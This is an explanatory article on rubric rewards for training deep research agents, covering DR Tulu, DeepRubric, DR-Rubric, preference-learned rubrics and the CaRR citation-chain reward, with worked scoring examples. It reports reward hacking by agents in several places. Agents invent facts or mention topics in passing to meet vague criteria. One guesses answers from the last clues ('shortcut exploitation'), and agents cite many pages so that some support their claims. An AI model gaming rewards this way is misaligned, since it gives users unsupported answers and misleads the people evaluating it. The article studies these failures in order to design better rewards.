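# Rubric rewards for long-form research reports and agentic tasks

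## How a rubric turns a research report into a reward

A deep research agent is a language model that plans, calls search tools over many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell them, and several research groups have released open versions. Training one with reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every attempt, but it is not obvious how to score a research report. One approach, which spread in 2025 and 2026, is to list what a good report on the question should contain, have a second language model check the report against that list, and use the resulting score as the reward.

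### One request, from search to report

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces most of one run of the DR Tulu agent, an open model with eight billion parameters. The task is to explain how narrow and broad approaches to reporting on corporate social responsibility (CSR) differ in their scope and in the stakeholders they address. The model first writes a plan to find definitions of the two terms and then compare them with published reporting standards. It searches Google and gets back snippets of text, each with an identifier. According to one snippet, from an academic article on mandatory CSR reporting, the choice between narrow and broad depends partly on views about the intended scope and audience. The model notes what is still missing and searches again, for a stakeholder standard called AA1000. It stops after three searches, although it has found no paper that defines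 the two terms outright.

The model then writes the report. Narrow reporting covers a few issues, often the ones the law requires, and is meant for investors, regulators and creditors. Broad reporting covers more issues and is also meant for employees, communities, customers and suppliers. Nearly every claim (a factual statement that a reader can check against a source) includes the identifier of a snippet. A trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

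An answer key doesn't help in marking this report. Another report could build the contrast around different standards and be just as good, while a third could use the same headings and get the law wrong. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for scientific agents, starts from the same difficulty, that any question has many acceptable long answers and scoring them is hard even with model answers. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, call a definitive "ground truth" for complex research queries almost impossible. The citations are no easier to mark. In the CSR report, the snippet about scope and audience is cited again to support the flat statement that a broad approach targets a broader audience. The snippet more or less supports that statement, but an answer key can't record a judgment like that.

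Developers of most earlier open agents avoided this problem by training them on short factual questions with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer or end state is correct. If the answer is a name or a date, a program can check it by comparing two strings. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that this reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind the answer. The skill also carries over unevenly to long reports. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Search-R1, an agent trained this way, averaged 14.9 points on four long-form benchmarks, against 65.6 for DR Tulu. Part of that gap arises because one of the benchmarks requires citations, which Search-R1 doesn't provide. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent also trained mainly on short answers, reached 50.0, which suggests that such training can help with long reports, though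 the agent still scored 15.6 points below DR Tulu.

### The score

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one task, and each criterion is one checkable statement. The language model that decides whether a criterion is met is the judge. In DR Tulu's training the judge is GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives the question, the report and a single criterion, with an instruction to judge nothing else, and returns 0, 1 or 2. The training code halves that, so each verdict $v_k$ is 0, 0.5 or 1. With $w_k$ for the weights, the rubric score is

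$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

The numerator is the sum of each verdict times its weight. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a report that meets every criterion with a positive weight and commits no faults scores 1. A negative weight marks a penalty, and a verdict of 1 on a penalty means that the report commits that fault.

Suppose the CSR question came with the following rubric (an invented one), and a judge returned these verdicts on some report:

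| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that narrow reporting covers few, often legally required, issues | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Names the audience of each approach | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ties the contrast to a published standard | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Admits that the sources do not define the terms outright | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies retrieved text word for word | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The products sum to 4 and the positive weights sum to 8, so the score is 4/8 = 0.5. Without the copying, the score would have been 0.75.

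A weighted sum lets a report make up for missing an important criterion by meeting less important ones. Suppose a second report misses the most important criterion but fully meets the other three and copies nothing. It scores 5/8, or 0.625, and beats the report that got the main point right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and treats it as the weak point of the scheme. The paper also clips the score to between 0 and 1. Without clipping, a report with enough penalties would score below zero.

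### From scores to learning

The model being trained is called the policy, and one attempt sampled from it is called a rollout. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the policy learns to imitate example trajectories. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 16,000 trajectories, most of them produced by GPT-5, to teach it to plan, search and cite before using any rewards.

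The reinforcement learning that follows is typically Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same prompt (eight in DR Tulu), and the judge scores each one. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which is the distance from the group's mean measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

Say four rollouts score 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0, 0.04, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 0.14. The advantages are therefore 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the text of the 0.7 rollout more likely and the text of the 0.3 rollout less likely. The two average rollouts get no push in either direction. Within a rollout, the same advantage applies to everything the model wrote: plan, search queries and prose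 alike. (The search results are exempt, because the model did not write them.)

Only differences within the group therefore affect training. If the positive weights behind those four scores sum to 10, adding a criterion of weight 10 that every rollout passes raises the scores to 0.75, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The spread and standard deviation both halve, so the advantages are still 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. The advantages also stay the same if every rollout fails the new criterion, so in either case half the rubric's weight has no effect on training.

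A criterion that every rollout passes can still be worth keeping, because if the policy later gets worse on it, some rollouts will fail it and it will count again. DR Tulu, which adds new criteria during training, keeps the initial ones throughout. Among the added criteria, it deletes any that gave every rollout the same verdict and keeps at most the five that best separate the rollouts.

The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that small differences in score can count as much as large ones. Four rollouts scoring 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 get exactly the same advantages as the four above. When the reports in a group are nearly equal, a single mistaken verdict can decide which of them the update reinforces, and the update is as strong as if the difference had been large and real.

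### Where the method comes from

Rubric rewards began with single answers rather than research reports. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots, grades each reply against criteria that physicians wrote. Soon afterwards, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such criteria as a training signal. For each medical or scientific prompt, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, working from a reference answer. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, then produced 16 responses, and a judge scored them. (An outcome reward can be written as a rubric with one criterion, of weight 1, that a program can check.) In the best version, the judge saw the whole list at once and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. Compared with a judge that simply rated each response from 1 to 10, this version gained up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science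 test, both in relative terms. That judge was a weak baseline. Compared with a judge that could see the reference answer, the gains in the main experiment were small, though in a run trained on HealthBench's own prompts the rubric version scored 35.9% and the reference-based one 31.7%. Using one generic list for all prompts did worse because it missed what each prompt required.

### What changes with a long report

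The responses in that experiment were short, with a context length of 3,584 tokens (word fragments). DR Tulu's training allows 16,384 tokens for a response, so a judge must find one point in a much longer text. A list of required content also does not discourage padding. That matters because deep research systems err more often by straying off topic than by inventing content, according to an initial analysis in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026).

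Citations are also new. On a benchmark of computer-science questions, DR Tulu averaged about 36 citations per answer and OpenAI's agent about 80. A judge that sees only the report can confirm that a citation is there, but checking whether the source supports the claim requires fetching the source.

The judge may also lack the facts it needs to grade a report, because research questions often concern recent or obscure matters that no model learned about in training. If a criterion only requires the report to discuss the latest benchmarks, a judge without a search tool has little basis for telling a real benchmark from a made-up one. Shao and colleagues warn that a policy can satisfy this kind of criterion by mentioning the topic in passing or by inventing facts.

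An agent also makes a series of decisions before it finishes a report. On the same computer-science benchmark, DR Tulu makes about four tool calls per question and Tongyi DeepResearch makes 23. A single score for the report cannot distinguish a good search followed by bad writing from a bad search followed by good writing, and GRPO reinforces or discourages all the steps together. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that evaluation has a similar problem, because a grade for the final report alone does not adequately reflect how well an agent reasons and searches.

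Finally, rollouts take a lot of time and compute. DR Tulu's final run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours, compared with 136 GPU-hours for the fine-tuning. Each of its 4,000 steps used 32 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, or roughly a million rollouts in total, and each one also had to be judged. More hardware would not have sped up the run, because the search services limited how fast the team could query them. The team ran out of search credits more than once, and the model trained for a while on error messages. Even a working search engine adds noise. When Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice in quick succession, the two top-ten lists shared fewer than eight results on average. Two rollouts that send the same query may therefore get different evidence, so some of the difference in their scores is luck. Caching repeated queries removes some of this noise during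 training.

### The four benchmarks

A rising training score is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because it depends on the training rubric and judge. During DR Tulu's development, the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on outside tests. Four such tests recur in this literature.

Domain experts wrote the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, which span 22 fields and are half in Chinese and half in English. A judge grades each report for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. Du and colleagues then divide the report's points by the combined points of that report and a reference report from Google's agent, so a score of 50 out of 100 means the two reports earned equal points. A separate check covers the citations.

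ScholarQA-CS2 (SQAv2) is the part of *AstaBench* whose test set has 100 real computer-science questions. Hwang and colleagues describe its score as the average of four measures: the share of necessary points covered, the share of paragraphs that address the question, the share of claims that their citations fully support, and the share of citations that at least partly support their claim.

ResearchQA takes its questions and rubrics from survey articles in 75 academic fields. Deep research systems normally answer a 776-question subset, and their result is the average rubric score.

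HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics from a project involving 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Some criteria subtract points for harmful content, so a system can score below zero. One open agent in the DR Tulu comparison scored −13.

The results that Shao and colleagues report show how differently the four scales behave:

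| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| DR Tulu after SFT | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| DR Tulu after SFT and rubric training | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 |

OpenAI's figures for HealthBench and ResearchQA come from samples of 100 questions, so small gaps there aren't meaningful. DR Tulu's 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench, the lowest number in its final row, means that its reports earned roughly five-sixths as many points as the reference. Rubric training raised the SQAv2 score by 16 points to 88.3, and about 70% of that gain came from the two citation measures. Coverage of the necessary points rose from 81.4 to 92.4, while the share of citations that support their claim rose from 65.3 to 90.5.

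## DeepRubric and learned rubric writers: where the criteria come from

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria by hand, but a training run needs criteria for thousands of questions, so a language model usually writes them. Developers give it the question, perhaps with some search results or a reference answer, and ask what a good report should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach query-first and argues that it involves too much guesswork, because a question of a sentence or two gives little idea of what the literature contains. If the model leaves out an important point, a rollout earns nothing for covering it. If the model asks for something that no source supports, a rollout can meet that criterion only with fabricated content. Either way, the developers spend compute on rollouts that teach the policy the wrong thing or nothing.

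### Evidence first, question last

DeepRubric, their method, reverses the order. It starts from the evidence, works out what a grader could check, and only then writes the question.

The evidence comes from two fixed collections, a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and the OpenScholar store of scientific papers. The pipeline picks a seed topic from one of them, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, turns the topic into a broad query, which is the root of a tree. The model reads passages retrieved from the collection and proposes narrower queries on different aspects of the topic, including at least one on risks or failures, one on alternatives and one on numbers. A new query joins the tree only if the collection has passages that help to answer it. The model splits the new queries in the same way, with up to six branches at the top and fewer further down, and stops three levels below the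 root. The average tree has about 55 queries, of which 39 are leaves, the queries that the model doesn't split.

A much smaller tree (an invented one, with round figures) might look like this:

- What does it take to supply a city with desalinated seawater?
  - How much energy does it need, compared with other sources?
    - Leaf A: How much electricity does reverse osmosis use? *About 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per cubic metre of water.*
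    - Leaf B: How much does recycling wastewater use? *Roughly a third to a half as much.*
  - What are the side effects and the history?
    - Leaf C: Where does the leftover brine go? *It sinks and spreads along the sea floor near the outlet.*
    - Leaf D: When did the first large plants open? *Around 1960.*

Next, the model works upwards. It picks a few leaves (five on average) that cover different aspects and drops the rest, here leaf D. It merges A and B into a query about the energy needs of the two water sources, then merges that query with C. The result is the training question, "Should a dry coastal city build more desalination plants or recycle more wastewater, given the energy each needs and the harm that brine may do?"

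The same leaves supply the criteria. A factual criterion requires the report to state something that a retrieved passage supports. A logical criterion requires a comparison, a synthesis or a conclusion, and comes without a passage. Each has a weight between 0 and 1. Two criteria from the desalination tree could be:

| Criterion | Type | Leaves | Weight | Passage for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
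| States that reverse osmosis uses about 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre | Factual | A | 0.8 | The one behind leaf A |
| Compares the energy needs of both sources and concludes which to expand first | Logical | A, B | 0.9 | None |

A model that had seen only the question might well have written the criterion "a discussion of energy use", which a report could satisfy with any number. A report that gives 30 kWh fails the factual criterion. The judge can check the figure against the passage, which it receives along with the criterion.

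Finally, GPT-5.1 checks each question against its criteria and keeps, revises or drops the pair. It may not add facts of its own, so any revised factual criterion must rest on the leaves that the first model picked. Of 9,838 pairs, it dropped 7.9%, revised 91.5% and left 0.6% unchanged. The 9,064 surviving pairs have seven criteria each on average, and 58% of the criteria are factual.

That is a lot of revision for a method whose main attraction is that the question and criteria should fit together from the start. A mismatch between them was the main reason for 56% of the revisions, so using the same tree for both evidently isn't enough to make them match.

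### The reward and the scores

The policy, DeepRubric-8B, starts from Qwen3-8B, as DR Tulu does. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on just 200 trajectories from GPT-5.1 and then ran GRPO on the other 8,864 pairs, with this reward:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The rubric term is the weighted average of the verdicts that an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gives on a scale from 0 to 4. The format term depends on whether the output has its required parts, such as a marked-off answer. The citation term measures how well the citations support the claims and how the report uses the citations. The search term is the number of tool calls divided by six, with a maximum of 1. A correctly formatted report with a rubric score of 0.6, a citation score of 0.5 and three tool calls would earn 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.65.

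Format and search account for 30% of the maximum reward but probably stop mattering early in training. Once all eight rollouts in a group have the right format and make six tool calls, their rewards can differ only on the rubric and the citations.

During training, the agent searched the same two collections that supplied the questions. For the tests, Zhu and colleagues switched it to live web search. The last row of the table shows the later results of Shao and colleagues, averaged over the same three benchmarks.

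| Model | SQAv2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric-8B after SFT | 79.5 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 60.8 |
| After 75 steps | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| After 140 steps | 86.0 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 68.3 |
| After 280 steps, with 18,000 pairs | 86.3 | 78.0 | 43.9 | 69.4 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 68.2 |
| DR Tulu, final version | 88.3 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 69.8 |

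DeepRubric-8B at 140 steps is level with the earlier DR Tulu and 1.5 points behind the final DR Tulu. Zhu and colleagues tested on only 200 ResearchQA questions and the 50 English tasks of DeepResearch Bench, so a difference of a point or less means little. They didn't report HealthBench results.

Training for longer on the original 9,000 or so pairs didn't help, and the average was 68.1 after 285 steps. It rose to 69.4 only when Zhu and colleagues doubled the number of pairs, which suggests that the policy had learned all it could from the smaller set.

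Three human evaluators also compared reports by DeepRubric-8B and DR Tulu on 30 questions, without knowing which system wrote which. By majority vote, DeepRubric-8B won 12 comparisons, lost 8 and tied 10. On factual support alone, it won 15 and lost 7. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a rough check, and 30 questions are too few to make it more than that.

### How much the tree contributes

To isolate the effect of the criteria, Zhu and colleagues kept the training questions and replaced only the rubrics. In one variant, a model wrote the criteria from the question alone ("closed-book"), and in another, it first ran a search on the question. They trained every variant for 75 steps.

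| Criteria | Average after 75 steps |
|---|---|
| Search-based | 63.3 |
| Closed-book | 64.8 |
| From the tree, unrevised | 65.6 |
| From the tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| From the tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tree provides most of the benefit. This is true when the baseline is the search-based criteria, over which the unrevised tree adds 2.3 points and revision adds another 1.5. But the closed-book criteria did better than the search-based ones, and the tree adds only 0.8 points over them, so revision accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. The revision doesn't depend on a proprietary model, since DeepSeek-V3.2 did it almost equally well.

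Searching first made the criteria worse, which is odd. Shao and colleagues found the opposite in their own 500-step test, where search-based criteria averaged 56.7 and closed-book ones 55.6. A single search may produce criteria about whatever the top results contain, which would help with some sets of questions and hurt with others. The gaps are also small enough that the order could change from run to run.

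A more direct test supports the tree more strongly. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and made a corrupted copy of each by changing three to five facts, such as a name, a year or a "not". They checked whether each rubric scored the original higher than the copy. Tree criteria did so 93.9% of the time and search-based ones 86.8%. The questions came from DeepRubric's own pool, which favours the tree. But the result makes sense, because a criterion that contains a particular fact is more likely to expose an error in it.

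### Is it really 13 times cheaper?

Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning took 750 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), "roughly 13×" fewer than DR Tulu. That comparison uses DR Tulu's earlier checkpoint at 1,900 steps, which took about 9,700 GPU-hours. DR Tulu's final run took 27,000 GPU-hours, 36 times as many as Zhu and colleagues used.

The comparison is reasonable because the two models have almost the same average score. For the final DR Tulu, the closest match is the DeepRubric run on 18,000 pairs, which scored 0.4 points lower. If each step took as many GPU-hours as in the shorter run, this run took about 1,500 GPU-hours, an eighteenth of DR Tulu's total.

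However, better criteria don't explain all of the 13-fold difference in GPU-hours. DR Tulu needed 486,400 rollouts, 6.8 times as many as DeepRubric-8B's 71,680. Dividing GPU-hours by rollouts gives about 72 seconds of GPU time per rollout for DR Tulu and 38 for DeepRubric-8B, a further factor of 1.9 that brings the total to 13.

DeepRubric's rollouts took less GPU time than DR Tulu's for reasons that have little to do with rubrics. DeepRubric's agent searched a local copy of its collections, while DR Tulu's had to wait for live search services. DeepRubric also used eight A100s, while DR Tulu used 8 to 16 H100s. Zhu and colleagues list the chips among the reasons their rollouts took less GPU time, but this seems mistaken because the H100 is newer and faster. On equal hardware, the gap in GPU-hours would probably be wider.

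The ablation suggests that the criteria explain only part of the reduction in rollouts. In the first 75 steps, the average rose by 6.3 points (from 60.8 to 67.1) with tree criteria, and by 4.0 with closed-book criteria and everything else the same. So most of the early improvement didn't require tree criteria. It may have come partly from the questions, which came from the trees, or from the larger batches (64 questions per step against DR Tulu's 32). The local collection may also have helped by removing the randomness of live search. Zhu and colleagues attribute the reduction to the method as a whole. That's fair for the questions, but other developers could use a local collection with any kind of rubric.

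DeepRubric estimates that all of its training cost about $1,700 and that DR Tulu's cost at least $30,000. Even if the method accounts for only part of that difference, many more groups can afford such experiments at the lower cost.

### Researching the criteria for an existing question

A developer who wants to train on real users' questions can't write the questions from a tree. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a given question instead. In their method, DR-Rubric, an agent researches the question over several rounds of search, using what it finds to choose the next query. It looks for what a grader would need to know, including the relevant facts, the constraints on a good answer and the usual mistakes. A model then turns these notes into short criteria. One of their examples requires the answer to cover at least two efficient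 attention methods (attention is a component of language models). Another forbids the claim that standard attention runs in O(n log n) time. The judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the unweighted average of these marks.

According to *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the NeurIPS conference has accepted the paper, and Xiaohongshu, the social media company behind much of the work, already uses the method in its business.

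Mei and colleagues trained one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B with criteria from different sources. They tested it on research tasks and on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro.

| Who wrote the criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 73.8 |
| Existing datasets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 74.8 |
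| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 75.0 |
| The policy itself, round 1 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 77.5 |
| The policy itself, round 3 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 78.0 |

GPT-5's criteria led to slightly better results on the research tasks than criteria from existing datasets, including ResearchQA's own. The criteria the policy wrote for itself improved its exam results but made almost no difference on DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5 wrote about 24 criteria per question, averaging five words each, while the policy wrote about ten longer ones, so GPT-5's rubrics may simply have rewarded broader coverage.

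The evidence on rubric size is less clear than Mei and colleagues suggest. They describe a steady rise in research scores as rubrics grow, but the average scores for their four rubric sizes, from smallest to largest, are 48.7, 45.4, 49.4 and 50.6. On the exams, the smallest rubrics produced the highest scores.

This comparison varies who writes the criteria but doesn't compare criteria written with and without the research step, so it can't show how much the research adds. To support their efficiency claim, Mei and colleagues stress that they used 1,000 to 3,000 training examples against 25,000 for DR Tulu, but as 机器之心 points out, comparing example counts isn't the same as matching computation. DR Tulu also scored 35.5 on DeepResearch Bench in Mei and colleagues' tests, compared with 45.4 in Shao and colleagues' tests. Mei and colleagues ran every model on a simulated search service, which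 may not have suited an agent trained on live search.

Letting the policy write its own criteria would remove the need for an expensive outside model, but it stops working after a few rounds. Mei and colleagues tested this by repeating the cycle on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 after the third round to 22.7 after the fourth, and training broke down in the fifth. Each round's criteria came from a model that the previous round had already distorted, so the errors accumulated.

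They propose an early warning. Let $P_n$ be the share of scores in round $n$ that are either 0 or at least 0.99. Training should stop when

$$P_n > \max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1})$$

In this run $P$ was 0.096, then 0.054, then 0.195. Twice 0.054 is only 0.108, so the threshold for the third round was 0.15. $P$ exceeded it, so the rule would have stopped training one round before the collapse. The rule gave a similar warning on a 14-billion-parameter model. Two models are too few to show that the threshold would suit other set-ups, but $P$ is easy to track.

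### Learning criteria from readers' choices

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, derive rubrics from readers' preferences rather than from documents. Writing a rubric for every question takes an expert a long time, but choosing the better of two reports is easier. They therefore collected such choices and trained a model to write rubrics that agree with them.

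The dataset has 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair on one question. Lv and colleagues generated several reports per question, removed those with obvious factual errors or muddled citations, and kept the best two so that the choice would be hard. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared the reports. Three experts judged each pair on criteria such as usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question, and the majority decided. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and less often on the arts.

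The rubric generator then learns through GRPO, with each rollout now a rubric instead of a report. A judge scores both reports on every criterion, and the rubric earns +1 if the experts' choice gets the higher weighted average and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with weights 3 and 1, and the preferred report scores 0.8 and 0.4 on them while the other scores 0.6 and 0.9. The averages are 0.70 and 0.675, so the rubric earns +1. If the weights were 1 and 3, the averages would be 0.50 and 0.825, and the rubric would earn −1. The generator therefore learns how much each point matters to readers as well as which points to include. A second judge adds a smaller reward for rubrics that look sensible and complete, and a badly formatted rubric loses a point.

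Lv and colleagues checked how often rankings from each kind of rubric matched the experts' choice on pairs left out of the generator's training. They also used the rubrics to train one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and scored it on DeepResearch Bench.

| Criteria | Agreement with experts | DeepResearch Bench after training |
|---|---|---|
| (No training) | – | 41.8 |
| One fixed list for all questions | 48.8% | 42.9 |
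| Written by GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Generator after SFT on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The fixed list did no better than chance, although the pairs were close by design. GPT-5's rubrics did better, but barely better than asking GPT-5 directly which report was preferable (59.9%). Training on preferences added about five points. With roughly 565 test pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

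Lv and colleagues regard the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical upper limit, and 65.7% as close to it. The true limit is probably higher, because the test labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than one expert's opinion. A good enough model could therefore agree with the labels more often than two experts agree with each other.

The gain on DeepResearch Bench is surprising. The preference-trained rubrics improved the agent by 7.5 points, while the other rubrics improved it by one or two. It's hard to see why five extra points of agreement should make so much difference, and the experiment is worth repeating with another set of readers. The method also requires a lot of compute. Lv and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the agent and another 192 to run the judge.

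Another difficulty is that DeepResearch Bench scores reports on qualities such as depth and readability, which are close to what the experts had in mind when they chose. A reader can judge most of these qualities without opening the sources. Suppose two reports answer the desalination question, and the clearer and more decisive one wrongly gives 30 kWh per cubic metre instead of 3 or 4. Many readers would still prefer it. A generator that learned from their choices could write criteria that reward the clear recommendation and never mention the figure, and the benchmark's report scores might rise too. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that factual accuracy remains hard to assess.

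DeepRubric's factual criterion would catch that error, and anyone who doubts the criterion can look up the passage behind it. But the passage may be wrong or out of date. If desalination plants have become much more efficient since the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a report with the current figure will lose points. This rarely happens in training, because the agent searches the same collections, but that also means it gets little practice with newer evidence that contradicts older evidence. Zhu and colleagues add that their collections may not cover clinical, legal or company research well, and that the questions reflect what the collections contain rather than what people ask.

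Criteria backed by evidence seem the safer starting point for an agent whose reports people will rely on, since a reader can notice bad organisation but will often miss a wrong number. Readers' choices could still help decide how much weight each supported point gets. In DeepRubric a language model sets those weights by its own judgment, but a generator like Lv and colleagues' could learn them from readers' choices instead. None of the three groups has tried this.

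## CaRR: rewarding a chain of cited evidence

DeepRubric has to build a tree of evidence before it can write criteria that fit the question. A multi-hop question already contains its criteria, because it describes its answer through a chain of clues, and each clue is a fact that the agent should establish. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) turn these clues into a rubric. They call the reward Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) and the version of GRPO that uses it C-GRPO.

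The agents in CaRR write a short explanation with citations and an exact answer, usually a name, rather than a long report. The right answer is known, so an outcome reward can be used, but an agent can learn bad habits from that reward.

### Guessing from the last clues

One of the training questions begins with an organisation that raises money for three health bodies. One is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse" and that later occupied the site of a religious college. The college's city is famous for its stone buildings and was once a national capital. Its buses serve a royal military school and an intercity depot with access to a major highway. A scenic stretch of that highway, beside an international river, later became a separate road. The task is to identify who took over that road in the early 1970s.

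The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, in Ontario. An agent trained with GRPO on outcome rewards alone gave that answer after 21 rounds. It had recognised the road from the last few clues and cited the road's Wikipedia page. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the city but never identified it, and decided that the explanation could leave it out. Because the final answer is correct, an outcome reward gives this response full marks.

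Zhang and colleagues call this shortcut exploitation. It works because a few clues are often enough to identify the answer, even when the question contains many. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running a strong search agent on several public sets of training questions. In one set, successful attempts took about 50 retrieval calls on average, but the answer had appeared by the second or third round.

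The habit can lead to wrong answers when the last clues are vague. A question from BrowseComp, a test with short but hard-to-find answers, asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy once helped with a novel. Most of the clues concern the spy's husband and child. After 37 rounds the GRPO agent had identified none of them. It settled on David Ignatius, an American who writes spy novels, and answered "American", with citations. The C-GRPO agent worked for 54 rounds, identified the spy as Nadezhda Ulanovskaya and the journalist as Godfrey Blunden, and correctly answered "Australian".

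### From clues to criteria

Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts and replaces every unknown with a placeholder, using E0 for the answer. The model must not guess what the placeholders stand for. The criteria stay the same throughout training.

The table shows one way to split the Ontario question, with verdicts for an invented response. This response gives the right answer and names everything except the fundraising organisation, but it doesn't have a source for every fact.

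| | Criterion | Names given | Supported | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1 raises money for three health bodies | No | – | – |
| 2 | E1 supports E2, a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse" | No | – | – |
| 3 | E2 moved to the site of E3, a former religious college | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | E3 stood in E4, a city famous for its stone buildings after a great fire | Yes | No | – |
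| 5 | E4 was once a country's capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | E4's buses serve E5, a royal military school | Yes | No | – |
| 7 | E4's buses serve E6, an intercity depot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | E6 gives access to E7, a major highway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | A scenic stretch of E7 became a separate road, E8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Oversight of E8 passed to E0 in the early 1970s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
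| | **Total** | **8** | **6** | **5** |

First, the judge reads the final response and looks for an explicit name for each placeholder. A criterion passes this step only if the response names everything in it, so the first two criteria fail here. The names don't have to match the ones the question's author had in mind, so nobody has to record the correct intermediate steps, but a wrong name can also pass.

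Next, a program extracts the web addresses that the response cites and collects whatever text the agent saw from those pages during its search. The judge then decides whether this text fully supports each remaining criterion, with the names filled in. It doesn't need to know any Canadian history, because it is given the text. Criterion 4 fails because none of the cited pages mentions the fire.

The program extracts at most 20 addresses. Without a cap, an agent could cite every page it had come across in the hope that some of them supported its claims. Even with the cap, the judge considers all the cited pages together, so a fact can pass even if its source is cited beside a different sentence. ClaimProbe, a method for open reports, checks one claim at a time instead.

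The last check is a graph search. The program creates a node for every named entity and every supported criterion, and links each entity to the criteria that mention it. Starting from E0, it follows the links as far as they go. Here it goes from the commission to the road, the highway, the depot and the city, reaching criteria 10, 9, 8, 7 and 5. It can't reach criterion 3, because the hospital and the college are linked to the city only through criterion 4, which failed.

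This check stops an agent from earning reward for easy facts unrelated to its answer. Many cities were once capitals. If the response named Philadelphia as E4 and cited a page about its time as the US capital, criterion 5 would pass the first two checks. But no page would connect Philadelphia's buses to the depot in Ontario, so the criterion would earn no reward.

Because of the graph search, the credit a response loses for failing one criterion depends on where that criterion is in the graph. A response that fails only criterion 1 keeps credit for the other nine. If it fails only criterion 9, the search stops at the road and only criterion 10 counts, even though nine facts have good sources.

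### The reward for one response

The rubric reward is the share of criteria that pass all three checks, with equal weights, so the invented response gets 5/10 = 0.5. C-GRPO then divides by the highest rubric reward among the rollouts for the same question. If the best one has 0.8, the normalised value $\hat{R}_r$ is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The full reward combines this with the outcome reward $R_o$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

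$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

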